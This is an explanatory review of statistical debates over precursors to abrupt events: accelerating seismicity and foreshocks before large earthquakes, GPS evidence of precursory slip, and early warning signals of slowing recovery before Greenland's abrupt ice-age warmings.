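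The researchers compared the whole distribution of C for the 42 real main shocks with the distribution for each kind of synthetic catalogue. The real and ETAS catalogues both had many main shocks with a C below about 0.2, while synthetic catalogues without clustering in time had few. This was true whether the researchers required at least four earthquakes in a window or at least ten.

If the researchers had stopped after the first two kinds of catalogue, they would have confirmed the 1998 result with a larger sample and a fairer search. The search explains part of the apparent acceleration, and aftershocks explain enough of the rest that no significant difference remains.

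Hardebeck and colleagues chose the triggering parameters for the ETAS catalogues to match how many aftershocks California earthquakes have within 10 and 30 days, not to produce acceleration. Their statistical test was also biased toward the claim, because it treats the 42 values of C as independent even though the windows overlap. This exaggerates any difference between real and synthetic data.

The test's weak point is its statistical power. Hardebeck and colleagues do not report checking whether it detects an acceleration deliberately built into the data. With 42 main shocks, the test could miss an acceleration that precedes only a few large earthquakes. It is much stronger evidence against the original claim that acceleration precedes all of them.

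### Does the region grow with the earthquake?

Bowman and colleagues had a second argument. Larger main shocks seemed to have larger regions of acceleration around them, with the logarithm of the best radius R rising by about half a unit for each unit of magnitude M:

log R = 0.5 M + constant

To see how the radius varied with magnitude, the researchers added four earthquakes to the original eight, so that magnitudes ran from about 4.8 to 8.6. A physical process might well produce a rule linking the two. Such a rule would also solve the problem of the flexible search, because an analyst could calculate the radius instead of choosing the best one.

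Hardebeck and colleagues tried that, taking the radius from the published rule and the duration from a similar line fitted to the published start dates. With these values, none of the eight main shocks had a C below 0.7. Small changes in radius add whole clusters of earthquakes to the circle or remove them, so an approximate radius is not useful.

They traced the rule to the magnitude cut-off. Bowman and colleagues had generally counted earthquakes down to two magnitude units below the main shock, so the cut-off is 5.5 for a main shock of magnitude 7.5 and 4.5 for one of magnitude 6.5. Earthquakes above the higher cut-off are about a tenth as common, so a circle needs about ten times the area, or √10 ≈ 3.2 times the radius, to contain as many. The logarithm of the radius therefore increases by about 0.5 for each unit of magnitude, which is the slope of the published rule. This calculation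 assumes that earthquakes are spread evenly and that each fit needs a similar number of them, but it requires no physics of rupture.

When Hardebeck and colleagues used a cut-off of magnitude 4 for all eight main shocks, neither the best radius nor the best duration increased with the main shock's magnitude. Eight earthquakes between magnitudes 6.5 and 7.5 are a small sample for detecting such an increase. Still, the original rule had looked convincing only after Bowman and colleagues added the four others, which they had picked from outside their study's limits.

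### Revised versions of the method

Later work tried to make the search less arbitrary. Mignan, Bowman and King (2006), in *An observational test of the origin of accelerating moment release*, attribute the acceleration to the last stage of loading, when stress is rising across the region around the future rupture. If they are right, analysts should replace circles with the areas where the movements that load the fault also raise stress on its surroundings. They reported lower values of C in these areas than in those where stress had fallen.

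Hardebeck and colleagues object that the comparison favoured the loaded areas. Mignan and colleagues had found the best circle and then divided it, and the loaded part usually filled more of it. They had also set C to 1 wherever a part contained fewer than five earthquakes, which happened in the unloaded part for two of nine main shocks. Hardebeck and colleagues ran two separate searches for each of nine main shocks, one using only earthquakes in loaded areas and the other using earthquakes in loaded and unloaded areas together. The loaded areas alone gave a lower C for three main shocks, a higher C for five and the same C for one.

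Two other revisions did no better when tested against ETAS catalogues. One fixed the exponent m at 0.3, the value earlier studies had suggested, which makes the curve less flexible. The real data did not support that value, since the best-fitting exponents were scattered over the whole permitted range. The other revision removed aftershocks before the search, on the reasoning that they hide the underlying acceleration. When Hardebeck and colleagues removed them from the real and synthetic catalogues, strong accelerations became rarer in both by about the same amount.

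Guilhem, Bürgmann and Freed (2013), in *Testing the Accelerating Moment Release (AMR) Hypothesis in Areas of High Stress*, tested the loading idea more realistically. Their stress model for California included the earthquakes above magnitude 7 since 1812, the slow adjustment of the crust after each one, and the steady build-up of stress between them. They then mapped changes in earthquake activity across southern California from 1955 to 2005, using a fixed radius, duration and magnitude range. They found no convincing match between these changes and areas of high stress, and concluded that the method has limited use for assessing hazard there.

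The critical-point theory is harder to refute than the method because it allows two exceptions that together make almost any individual outcome fit. Bowman and colleagues wrote that a failure to find accelerating regions would invalidate the theory. But they also allowed that a large earthquake without acceleration may strike a region that was already critical, and that acceleration without a large earthquake may mean that no large earthquake has started yet.

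### Foreshocks and the effect of stacking

A related dispute concerns the last months, days and hours before an earthquake. Bouchon, Durand and colleagues (2013), in *The long precursory phase of most large interplate earthquakes*, studied 62 earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more around the North Pacific between 1999 and 2011. Half occurred at plate boundaries and half within plates. The researchers used a 50 km radius for every earthquake, which removes much of the freedom of choice that had undermined the earlier work.

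The largest earthquake in the four days before the main shock occurred within the last eight hours for 42 percent of main shocks at plate boundaries, compared with 16 percent inside plates. Bouchon and colleagues also aligned the sequences at the main shock and averaged them. At plate boundaries, average activity was nearly constant until about two months before the main shock. It rose more clearly from about 20 days before, and faster again in the last two days and the last hours. They suggested that the plate boundary begins to slip slowly before it ruptures, and that this slip causes the foreshocks by breaking small stuck patches.

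To test individual sequences, they compared each with 1,000 random ones containing the same number of earthquakes. They counted a sequence as accelerating if the probability that the acceleration was not due to chance exceeded 70 percent, a lenient threshold that about 30 percent of random sequences should pass. Inside plates, 23 percent of the real sequences passed, no more than chance would produce, but at plate boundaries 67 percent did. The random sequences had no clustering, however, so this comparison has the same flaw as the 1998 test.

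Felzer, Page and Michael (2015), in *Artificial seismic acceleration*, agree that the plate-boundary earthquakes had significantly more foreshocks. They dispute that these foreshocks predict large earthquakes in particular, and attribute the acceleration to stacking. If a foreshock is simply an earthquake that triggers a larger one, the delay between the two follows Omori's law, as for any aftershock, so short delays are much more common per unit of time than long ones.

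Suppose that 30 main shocks each have a single foreshock, with delays between 0.1 and 100 days that follow a 1/t law. About ten of the foreshocks will come 10 to 100 days before the main shock, ten will come 1 to 10 days before, and ten will come in the last day. The stacked rate is therefore about 0.1 a day in the first period, 1 a day in the second and 11 a day in the third. This rate rises about a hundredfold, but no individual sequence accelerates because each has only one foreshock.

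Bouchon and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by simulating their sequences with an ETAS model, and they found that clustering contributed little to the acceleration in the stack. The disagreement is therefore about whether the model produced enough triggered earthquakes. *Foreshocks Are Not Predictive of Future Earthquake Size*, a conference paper by Page, Felzer and Michael (2014), reports that the model underestimated the rise that triggering produces, and that the catalogues were less complete than Bouchon and colleagues had assumed. An ETAS model's parameters are set from data, so incomplete data can make it a poor null model.

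Bouchon and colleagues also argued that the last foreshock before a subduction earthquake, where one plate dives under another, was very unlikely to have triggered it because it was too far away. The last foreshock was on average about 25 km from the start of the main rupture and typically broke a patch only about 250 m across, and they held that earthquakes rarely trigger others beyond about twice their own size. This is a reasonable point against direct triggering by the last foreshock, but an earlier, larger one could have been the trigger. The distance limit is also open to dispute, because in the simulations of Hardebeck and colleagues, aftershocks become steadily rarer with distance, following a rule based on observations, and do not stop at twice the size of the rupture.

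Testing whether foreshocks depend on the size of the coming main shock would separate the explanations more clearly. They should if the preparatory process is larger before larger main shocks, but not under the ETAS model, where the magnitude of a triggered earthquake is random. Bouchon and colleagues reported a stronger acceleration before large plate-boundary earthquakes than before smaller ones, according to Page and colleagues, whose own analysis did not confirm that the difference was significant.

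### More foreshocks than ETAS predicts

Several groups have since reported more foreshock activity than ETAS models produce, but others have found no excess. The review *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) comments that claims of ETAS failure "appear sensitive to methodological choices".

One such choice is how to decide which earthquakes are foreshocks. A common method links each earthquake to the earlier one that is closest by the measure

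η = (time between them) × (distance between them)^D × 10^(−bM)

where D describes how epicentres fill the map, b is the Gutenberg-Richter slope, and M is the magnitude of the earlier earthquake. A large earthquake thus reaches far forward in time and collects many aftershocks, while a small foreshock has little reach. Prabowo and colleagues tried the reverse, using the magnitude of the later earthquake. If it is two units larger and b is 1, this makes η a hundred times smaller, so a main shock collects more foreshocks.

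They ran both versions on 1,000 synthetic ETAS catalogues, in which they knew which earthquake had triggered which. The usual version missed some smaller foreshocks, and the reversed one came closer to the true number. The same happened in 1,000 catalogues from a model that adds foreshocks organised around the coming main shock. In the real catalogue of southern California, the reversed version found 30 to 40 percent more foreshocks in some magnitude classes. The synthetic results show that such an increase does not require a preparatory process. Comparing real and predicted foreshocks is therefore fair only if the analyst identifies both the same way.

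Hirose, Tamaribuchi and Maeda applied the same method to real earthquakes and to synthetic catalogues generated by the ETAS model. The method issues an alarm for a fixed period after each swarm of small earthquakes. The alarms scored better on the real earthquakes, and the real foreshocks accelerated more than the synthetic ones. This is evidence that ETAS leaves something out, but it does not yet show that the missing part is specific to large earthquakes.

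Koyama, Nishikawa and Nishimura (2025), in *Global investigation of foreshock acceleration prior to large earthquakes*, tested both points on 358 earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more from 2000 to 2024. They added a term to the ETAS rate that rises toward the time T of the main shock:

f(t) = L / (T − t + d)^q

L sets the strength of the acceleration, q sets its steepness, and d keeps the rate finite at the end. Because the rest of the model accounts for aftershocks, the new term should capture only acceleration beyond ordinary triggering. Koyama and colleagues fitted the term to each sequence separately, so stacking could not have produced the result.

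Earthquake activity accelerated significantly before about 2 percent of the large earthquakes, or around seven of the 358. In synthetic ETAS catalogues the share was about 0.3 percent, equivalent to one in 358. In a later account, Koyama and Nishikawa put the share before large earthquakes at 3 to 4 percent and again conclude that aftershocks alone cannot explain it. One of the clearest cases is a magnitude 6.9 earthquake off Japan in 2008, which had 15 foreshocks, about half of them in the 36 minutes before it.

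These results support Bouchon and colleagues' claim that triggering does not fully explain some accelerations, but contradict their claim that such accelerations precede most large plate-boundary earthquakes. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Bouchon and colleagues used regional catalogues that they considered complete down to about magnitude 2.5, whereas the global study started at 4.5 and could have missed sequences of small foreshocks. However, Koyama and colleagues obtained results similar to those of the global study from a more complete Japanese catalogue.

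Koyama and Nishikawa also fitted the model to the activity before randomly selected earthquakes, and again found a significant acceleration in about 2 percent of cases. They suggest that most of these accelerations come from slow slip that would have happened whether or not a large earthquake followed. GPS stations may be able to detect slow slip directly. In these data, an acceleration would have given a forecaster no extra reason to expect a large earthquake instead of an ordinary one.

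## GPS signs of fault slip in the hours before large earthquakes

Slow slip is fault movement too gradual to produce seismic waves, though it still shifts the ground above the fault. Using GPS records, the geophysicists Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported in *Science* in 2023 that faults slip faster and faster during the last two hours before large earthquakes. Two critics soon found that the signal disappears after a common noise correction. Bletery and Nocquet confirmed this in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* (2024), but argued that the correction may also remove real slip.

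### Adding up 3,026 records

Bletery and Nocquet collected GPS records from within 500 km of 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. Each of the 3,026 records gives a station's position every five minutes for the 48 hours before one earthquake. Any slip would be too small to see in a single record, so they combined the records as follows:

1. For each station, calculate the movement g that a small amount of slip would cause. The slip is at the hypocentre, the point where the earthquake later began, and in the same direction as the earthquake's own slip.
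2. At each time t, take the dot product of g and the recorded movement u(t), which measures how far the station has moved in the expected direction.
3. Divide by the station's noise variance σ², estimated from the first 24 hours, and add up the results for all stations and earthquakes.

The total, called a stack, is

S(t) = Σ u(t) · g / σ²

Suppose g is 3 units east and 4 units north. A station that moved 2 mm east and 1 mm north contributes 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 before the division by σ². One that moved 4 mm west and 3 mm north contributes −12 + 12 = 0, because it moved at right angles to the expected direction. Random movements should mostly cancel, while even very small movements in the expected directions add up.

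The stack fluctuated irregularly for 46 hours and then climbed roughly exponentially for the last two. On average, the apparent slip was equivalent to a magnitude 6.3 earthquake. Scientific American's *Subtle Movements That Precede Earthquakes Raise Questions about Predicting Disaster* quotes Bletery's estimate that detecting such slip on a single fault would take sensors at least 100 times more sensitive than today's. In the same article, the seismologist Lucy Jones objects that the analysis requires knowing when the main shock happened, and that the stacking may have produced the rise, as it can with foreshocks.

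To test the rise, Bletery and Nocquet smoothed the stack with a moving average of 1 hour 50 minutes and calculated two statistics. The first, r, is the last smoothed value divided by the highest value in the preceding 46 hours. The second, n, is the number of consecutive rising points at the end. They found r = 1.82 and n = 23.

They then needed stacks from times when no large earthquake followed. *Scripts to reproduce the results of "The precursory phase of large earthquakes"* (2023), the code published with the original paper, shows how they made them. For each real earthquake, the program calculates stacks for four "fake earthquakes" a day over a year, then adds up random combinations of them. The 2024 reply adds a second test, which randomises the phases of each earthquake's stack. Both tests used 100,000 synthetic totals.

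| Result at least as extreme as the real one | Random times | Randomised phases |
|---|---|---|
| r of 1.82 or more | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| n of 23 or more | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Both | 0.03% | 0.02% |

The original paper's estimate of the probability that noise produced the signal was 0.03 percent. The figure of 0.3 percent for r alone is more reliable, because n dropped sharply when Bletery and Nocquet added more recent earthquakes. They now consider r the better statistic. They also call the length of the smoothing window arbitrary.

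### Noise that stations share

Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard reanalysed the published data within days, using the paper's code. They removed the noise common to most stations in each network and found no two-hour slip (Owen, 2023, *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*).

Nearby stations share this common-mode noise because they use the same satellites and receive their signals through much the same atmosphere. An error in a satellite's orbit, for example, can make every station in a region appear to move together. Some of the shared movement is real but unrelated to faults, as when the ground shifts under the changing weight of air and water.

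Stations that share noise are not independent evidence. If N stations have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two is ρ, averaging them reduces the noise only as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent stations would. The stack has 355 stations for the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of March 2011 in Japan. With a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth about five independent ones.

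The effect of drift shared by the stations also depends on where they are. If they surround the hypocentre, the expected movements point in different directions, so the drift partly cancels in the stack. If the earthquake is offshore and all the stations are on land to one side, the expected movements are similar and the drift builds up.

The 90 earthquakes in the stack have very unequal weights, which weakens Bletery and Nocquet's assumption that shared noise would cancel across earthquakes at different times and places. The 2010 Baja California earthquake accounts for about 20 percent of the total, a 2014 earthquake off northern California for 11 percent, and Tohoku for 9 percent. By a standard formula, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, the stack averages out noise about as well as a dozen equally weighted earthquakes would.

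Surrogates must therefore preserve the noise that stations share. Shuffling each station's record separately would destroy it and make the surrogate stacks too smooth. Both tests in the table avoid this error. The first moves a whole network to another time, and the second randomises stacks in which the stations have already been added together. So the low probabilities do not come from treating 3,026 records as independent.

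### Removing the shared movement

The simplest filter, which is commonly used, averages the movements of stations too far away to show much fault slip and subtracts that average from every station. *Seismic swarms unveil the mechanisms driving shallow slow slip dynamics* (2024), a study of slow slip in northern Chile, used 13 stations more than 200 km away and found that skipping this step would have exaggerated the slip.

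Bletery and Nocquet applied such a filter to the 31 earthquakes with at least ten stations more than 200 km from the epicentre. Before filtering, the data for these earthquakes showed a rise like the one in the full stack, and the filter removed it. They then replaced every station's record with the average of the distant stations in its network, and a similar rise appeared, which showed that a movement identical at every station was enough to produce the pattern.

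They reply that distant stations also move when a fault slips. The movement shrinks with the square of the distance, but the number of stations grows at about the same rate. Stations more than 200 km away account for almost 30 percent of the total expected movement, so their average may include movement caused by the slip. The filter would then subtract that movement from every station's data.

To test whether this could happen, they added artificial slip to the 31 earthquakes, using records from the previous day as noise. GPS satellites return to the same place in the sky every 23 hours 56 minutes, so their errors tend to repeat. The filter hid the artificial slip, and a rise appeared in the stack of shared movements instead. Over the last two hours, the filtered stack's error in matching the artificial slip was 20 percent larger than that of the stack of shared movements.

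In their reply, Bletery and Nocquet also report that this result depends heavily on which noise they used. With noise from other time windows, the filter usually made the artificial slip easier to see. The disappearance of the real signal is therefore evidence against slip, but its strength depends on how often the filter hides slip of the claimed size, and they give no figure for that.

More elaborate filters may do better, but they can still leave noise. *Denoising of Geodetic Time Series Using Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2024) applied a neural network to GPS records from the Cascadia region of North America. The network's output still contained simultaneous bursts at many stations, which were probably common-mode errors.

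### Tests of time, place and direction

If the signal is shared noise, swapping the expected movements between stations should make little difference. Bletery and Nocquet therefore shuffled them 100,000 times among the stations that recorded the same earthquake. The median r was 1.23, so a typical stack still ended above its earlier maximum with the wrong expected movements. They accept that this suggests shared noise contributes substantially. With the correct movements, r was 1.79 (slightly lower than before, because they had to leave out earthquakes with only one station), and 6.5 percent of the shuffles gave an r at least that high. Without Tohoku, the figure was 8 percent. This test addresses the critics' explanation most directly, and neither result reaches the conventional 5 percent threshold.

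The researchers also moved the assumed source of the slip around a grid of 81 points, 50 km apart, and found the highest r at the true hypocentres. When they changed the assumed direction of slip, r stayed above 1.5 only within 30 degrees of the true direction. Part of that result is automatic, because reversing the slip reverses every expected movement and so turns any rise into a fall, whether or not the rise is real. All these tests use data from the same final two hours, so they are not separate confirmations.

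The low probabilities from random times are still hard to dismiss. The shared noise may have lined up by a rare coincidence, or the shared movement may contain real slip. The earthquakes themselves may also have disturbed the GPS positions calculated for the hours before them. Comparisons with quiet periods cannot rule this out, because those periods contain no earthquake.

### Weights, contamination and foreshocks

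The stack keeps its general shape if any one earthquake is left out, but the signal becomes much weaker without the three that have the largest weights. Bletery and Nocquet point out that these three are also the best recorded and supply about 40 percent of the expected signal, so a signal from real slip would also weaken without them.

The software that calculates GPS positions works through the data forward and then backward in time, so a station's sudden jump during an earthquake could in principle contaminate its earlier positions. But later positions should have almost no influence on earlier ones, because the software lets a station move about 17 m between successive positions, while the measurements are precise to about 1 cm.

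Bletery and Nocquet also replaced the expected movements with the jumps that the stations recorded. If leakage had caused the rise, this should have made it stronger, but the rise disappeared. They caution that many of the recorded jumps are mostly noise, and that leakage could also occur indirectly. If an earthquake moves some of the stations that track the satellites, it could distort the estimated orbits and clocks, and so shift the calculated positions of many stations together. They suggest moving an antenna by hand to measure direct leakage, and repeating the analysis with independently processed data.

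Foreshocks are a less likely explanation. To produce the whole signal, they would have to release as much energy as a magnitude 6.3 earthquake, on average, in the two hours before each main shock. Even if shared noise produced part of the signal, they would have to match an earthquake of at least magnitude 5.6. Earthquake catalogues would include foreshocks that large, but most main shocks have none.

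The reply also updates the stack to 109 earthquakes and 5,015 stations, which raises r to 2.1. The increase is encouraging for the claim but isn't an independent replication, because the new total includes the original 90 earthquakes. A stack of only the 19 added earthquakes would be a cleaner test. An earlier version of the analysis, Bletery and Nocquet's *Geodetic evidence that earthquakes start with precursory slip* (2023), reported the same two-hour signal from 78 earthquakes.

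### Tohoku and Türkiye

Tohoku seemed to offer the best chance of seeing slip before a single earthquake. The 2023 paper reported an acceleration there and a cycle that repeated about every 3.6 hours, which Rao describes in *GPS satellites may be able to detect earthquakes before they happen*. Bletery and Nocquet have since withdrawn their suggestion that the cycle was a possible precursor. The wave they fitted to the data was not unusual by itself. The cycle had stood out from other periods because the fitted formula also included a constant, which was large, probably because the fault was still slipping after a foreshock two days earlier.

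Tiltmeters measure changes in the slope of the ground without using satellites, so they provide an independent check on the acceleration. Hirose, Kato and Kimura (2024), in *Did Short‐Term Preseismic Crustal Deformation Precede the 2011 Great Tohoku‐Oki Earthquake?*, stacked tilt records in a similar way and found no acceleration in the last two hours. According to a summary by the Earthquake Research Institute, University of Tokyo (2025), the noise level of the tilt stack is equivalent to magnitude 6.4, compared with 6.9 for the slip claimed from GPS. That difference of 0.5 corresponds to more than five times the seismic moment, so the tiltmeters should have detected slip of the claimed size. However, they could have missed slip equivalent to magnitude 6.3, the average for all 90 earthquakes.

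The magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Türkiye in February 2023 at first looked like a much stronger case. In *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 24 stations and found an exponential rise with an r of 3.67. None of 192 fake earthquakes gave an r close to that, so the p-value is 1/193, or about 0.005. The signal was strongest at the true hypocentre, and it remained after they removed common-mode noise.

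The acceleration disappeared when Wang and colleagues processed the 48 hours of GPS data continuously. GPS analysts usually process each day separately, and small mismatches in the satellite data can make a station appear to jump at midnight, Universal Time. The earthquake struck at 01:17, or 77 minutes after midnight. One heavily weighted station had a jump of about 3 cm, which continuous processing removed. A 110-minute moving average turns a jump 77 minutes before the end of the record into a steady climb that is still under way when the record stops.

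The fake earthquakes did not expose this error because their times were random, so only about 16 of the 192 would have fallen within two hours after midnight. Fake earthquakes at 01:17 on other days would have been a fairer comparison, since each would have had a day boundary in the same place.

Wang and colleagues warn that day boundaries may also affect the global stack, though they have not recalculated it. By chance, seven or eight of 90 earthquakes would fall within two hours after midnight. The random times in the global test probably include similar boundaries, so this problem alone may not explain the low probabilities. Wang and colleagues also found apparent accelerations before two individual earthquakes, in July 2009 and August 2012. Similar patterns recurred daily in those records, which suggests interference from reflected satellite signals.

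### Observations that could settle the question

Slip at the hypocentre would move nearby stations more than distant ones, in directions that depend on each station's position relative to the fault. Common-mode noise would make the whole network appear to move together, without affecting tiltmeters. The most convincing evidence for slip would be an acceleration at GPS stations close to the hypocentre in the last two hours before the earthquake, with a matching change in tiltmeters or in strainmeters, which measure how the ground stretches.

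Many of the largest earthquakes start under the sea, where there are no continuously operating GPS stations, but pressure sensors on the sea floor can record vertical movement. *Spatiotemporal Evolution of Aseismic Slip Preceding the 2011 Tohoku-Oki Earthquake* (Hirata, Hino and colleagues, 2025) uses reprocessed pressure records to trace slow slip before Tohoku. Such records would support the GPS claim only if they showed slip accelerating in the final two hours, not just continuing after the foreshock.

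A single earthquake without an acceleration would not refute the claim, because Bletery and Nocquet say their average cannot show whether slip precedes all large earthquakes or only some. Evidence against the claim would have to come from a stack of tilt or strain records from many earthquakes, sensitive enough to detect an average slip equivalent to magnitude 6.3. If that stack showed no acceleration, shared noise or contamination would better explain the GPS signal.

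The existing GPS data could also yield a stronger test. Researchers could reprocess all records continuously with independent software and add artificial slip at many different times to find out how often each filter hides it. They could then choose a filter, smoothing window and threshold for r, and apply them unchanged, only to future earthquakes.

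## Slowing recovery before abrupt warmings in Greenland ice cores

Besides accelerations and oscillations, claimed precursors include critical slowing down, the slower recovery from disturbances expected near some tipping points. Researchers can use Greenland's ice to check for it before real events. Between about 110,000 and 12,000 years ago, the island repeatedly warmed by 5 to 16.5 °C within a few decades, then cooled over centuries or millennia. Climate scientists know these warmings, called Dansgaard-Oeschger events, best from ice cores, in which the ratio of heavy to light oxygen roughly indicates temperature.

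The cause of the abrupt warmings is still in dispute. Changing conditions may have gradually weakened the cold state until it could no longer last, and recovery from small disturbances should then have slowed beforehand. Alternatively, a chance fluctuation may have pushed the climate from a stable cold state into the warm one without warning. The answer matters because researchers look for the same slower recovery in the modern Atlantic overturning circulation.

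### Why slow recovery raises variance

In the red-noise model, a fraction a of any disturbance remains after one step, and each step adds a random shock of strength σ. Each shock is independent of what came before, so the variance v satisfies v = a²v + σ², which gives

v = σ²/(1 − a²)

If a is 0.5, the variance is σ²/0.75, or 1.33σ², and about 3 percent of a disturbance remains after five steps. If a is 0.9, the variance is σ²/0.19, or 5.26σ², and 59 percent remains. Shocks of the same strength produce about four times as much variance in the second case. The correlation between neighbouring values equals a, so variance and autocorrelation should both rise as a approaches 1.

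Stronger shocks also raise the variance, but they leave the autocorrelation unchanged. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) therefore argue in *Tipping points* that only a rise in both indicators can count as an early warning signal. If the autocorrelation rose while the variance stayed the same, the shocks would have to be weakening just enough to offset the effect of slower recovery on the variance.

### Sliding windows and Kendall's tau

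To follow the two indicators over time, an analyst first subtracts the slow trend, because it makes neighbouring values more alike and so inflates the autocorrelation. The analyst then calculates both indicators in a window of, say, 200 years, moves the window forward one step, and repeats the calculation up to the event. Short windows give noisy estimates, and long ones blur the change.

A common measure of whether an indicator rises is Kendall's tau. It compares every pair of values and counts a pair as concordant if the later value is higher and as discordant if it is lower:

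τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / [N(N − 1)/2]

Kendall's τ is 1 for a series that rises steadily and −1 for one that falls steadily. *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions* uses the example 2, 4, 3, 8. Five of its six pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

The standard p-value for τ assumes that the N values are independent, but overlapping windows share most of their data. If a 200-year window moves forward five years at a time, each data point affects 40 consecutive values of the indicator, so the indicator will drift up or down for long stretches by chance.

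Sørbye, Myrvoll-Nilsen and Rue (2026), in *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series*, measured the effect on simulated series whose memory never changed, using windows a quarter as long as the series to estimate memory. For series of 200 points, 5 percent of the τ values exceeded 0.52, whereas the textbook formula for 150 independent values puts that threshold at about 0.09. For 1,000 points, the simulated threshold was 0.55 and the textbook threshold was 0.04, so the textbook test gets worse with more data. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, also find that τ depends on window size, sampling rate and series length. A τ value is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to values from surrogates analyzed with the same windows.

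### Eight climate shifts and a negative result

Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, reported rising autocorrelation before all eight ancient climate shifts they examined. The shifts ranged from the end of the warm "greenhouse" Earth 34 million years ago to the drying of North Africa about 5,000 years ago. Two were abrupt warmings near the end of the last ice age, and later studies include both among the Greenland events. With windows half as long as each record, τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.83, and every textbook p-value was below 0.05.

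The researchers also ran their analysis on three sets of 1,000 surrogates: values redrawn at random, series with the same power spectrum as the data, and red noise. They concluded that about half of the eight trends may well have arisen by chance. One doubtful case is North Africa, where τ was 0.59 and the textbook p-value was 0.001. That record has only 40 data points, and its estimated autocorrelation was mostly negative, which is hard to interpret as slow recovery.

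Combining the eight surrogate p-values by Fisher's method gave a combined p-value below 0.003. This is good evidence that at least some of the trends were real, but not that slowing preceded all eight shifts. For example, three p-values of 0.01 and five of 0.5 combine to about 0.005. The three strongest cases, which also had the most detailed records, could have produced most of the result.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen objected that some of these records showed rising autocorrelation without rising variance. To see what a real warning should look like, they simulated two climates, each with two stable states. In one, a slow change in conditions made the occupied state disappear after 900 time units. In the other, conditions stayed constant and noise alone caused the jump. Autocorrelation and variance both rose before the jump in the first simulation, but neither rose in the second. The rise in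 autocorrelation was harder to detect because its estimates varied more.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen then examined 17 warmings in the NGRIP core from northern Greenland and found no significant increase in variance and autocorrelation before any of them. They concluded that noise had caused the warmings, which would make them almost unpredictable. The negative result does not establish this, because slow climate variations could have hidden a change in a faster part of the system. In 2016 Martin Rypdal proposed looking for these increases only in fluctuations lasting decades.

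### Twelve signals in one core

Boers (2018), in *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record*, followed up this idea with NGRIP data at five-year intervals. After filtering out variations slower than 100 years, he found that variance increased significantly before 12 of 17 warmings, autocorrelation before seven, and both before six.

With 17 events and a 5 percent threshold, some signals will appear by chance, so the total number must also be tested. Boers chose 17 random dates, counted how many had a significant increase in the interval before them, and repeated this 10,000 times. The 95 percent thresholds were nine events for variance, seven for autocorrelation and five for both together. The counts for variance and for both together exceeded their thresholds, but the count for autocorrelation only equalled the threshold. The dust record from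 the same core varies much as the oxygen ratio does, but it had only two increases in variance and one in both indicators.

A threshold of nine is surprisingly high. If each test had a 5 percent false positive rate, 17 random dates would produce fewer than one signal on average, and nine would almost never occur. Many more than 5 percent of the random dates must therefore have produced signals. This may be partly because random intervals can mix cold and warm periods, which differ in variance.

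The surrogates are another likely reason. Boers made them by removing the indicator's trend and randomising the phases of what remained, instead of randomising the ice-core data. These surrogates probably lack some of the slow drift that overlapping windows create, so ordinary drift in the real indicator looks exceptional. Using random dates for the count compensates for an overly lenient test, but it doesn't show which of the 12 signals are genuine.

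### The same events in four cores

Boers and Rypdal later re-examined their own findings with Clara Hummel in *Inconclusive early warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events across Greenland ice cores* (2025). They studied the same 17 warmings in four cores: NGRIP at intervals of 5, 10 and 20 years, NEEM at 10 years, and GRIP and GISP2 at 20 years.

They calculated variance and autocorrelation in 200-year windows, after removing variations with periods longer than 100 years. They also used two indicators based on wavelets, which are short waves used to measure how strongly a series fluctuates on a given timescale at a given date. The wavelet coefficient estimates variance within a chosen range of periods, and the local Hurst exponent estimates how long correlations last. Their test statistic was the slope of a straight line fitted to each indicator, not Kendall's tau.

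The test used 10,000 surrogates for each cold period, made from the oxygen data by phase randomisation. The slowest 5 percent of frequencies were left unchanged so that long trends survived. Each surrogate went through the same indicator calculation as the real data. An increase in the indicator counted as significant if fewer than 5 percent of the surrogates had a slope at least as steep.

The researchers changed the 2018 method one step at a time to find out why its results differed from theirs. The table shows how many of the 17 warmings had a significant signal in the five-year NGRIP record. The wavelet columns cover periods of 10 to 50 years.

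| Method | Variance | Autocorrelation | Both | Wavelet coefficient | Hurst exponent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2018 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Repeated in 2025 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| With new surrogates | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| With new indicator calculation as well | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| With new data processing as well | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The first difference comes from an error in the 2018 paper, which used the wavelet coefficient instead of the variance for one count. Almost all of the remaining drop came from the new significance test, which also had the largest effect of any change applied on its own.

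### How many signals are too many?

If each warming has a 5 percent chance of a false signal and the 17 warmings are independent, the number of false signals X follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(17, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(17−k)

The probability of three or more signals by chance is 5.03 percent, and the probability of four or more is 0.9 percent, so only a total of at least four is significant at the 5 percent level. Hummel and colleagues checked these probabilities by making 2,000 surrogates of the whole NGRIP record and placing 17 cold periods at random in each. The signal counts closely followed the binomial distribution, which shows that the new test for single events has about the right false positive rate.

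Their first draft, *Inconclusive Early warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events across Greenland ice cores* (2024), set the threshold at three signals. In the public reviews, the referee John Slattery pointed out that three signals just miss the 5 percent level, and that by the draft's reasoning even zero simultaneous signals would have been significant. The researchers agreed in their *Author's response to reviews* and corrected the threshold throughout.

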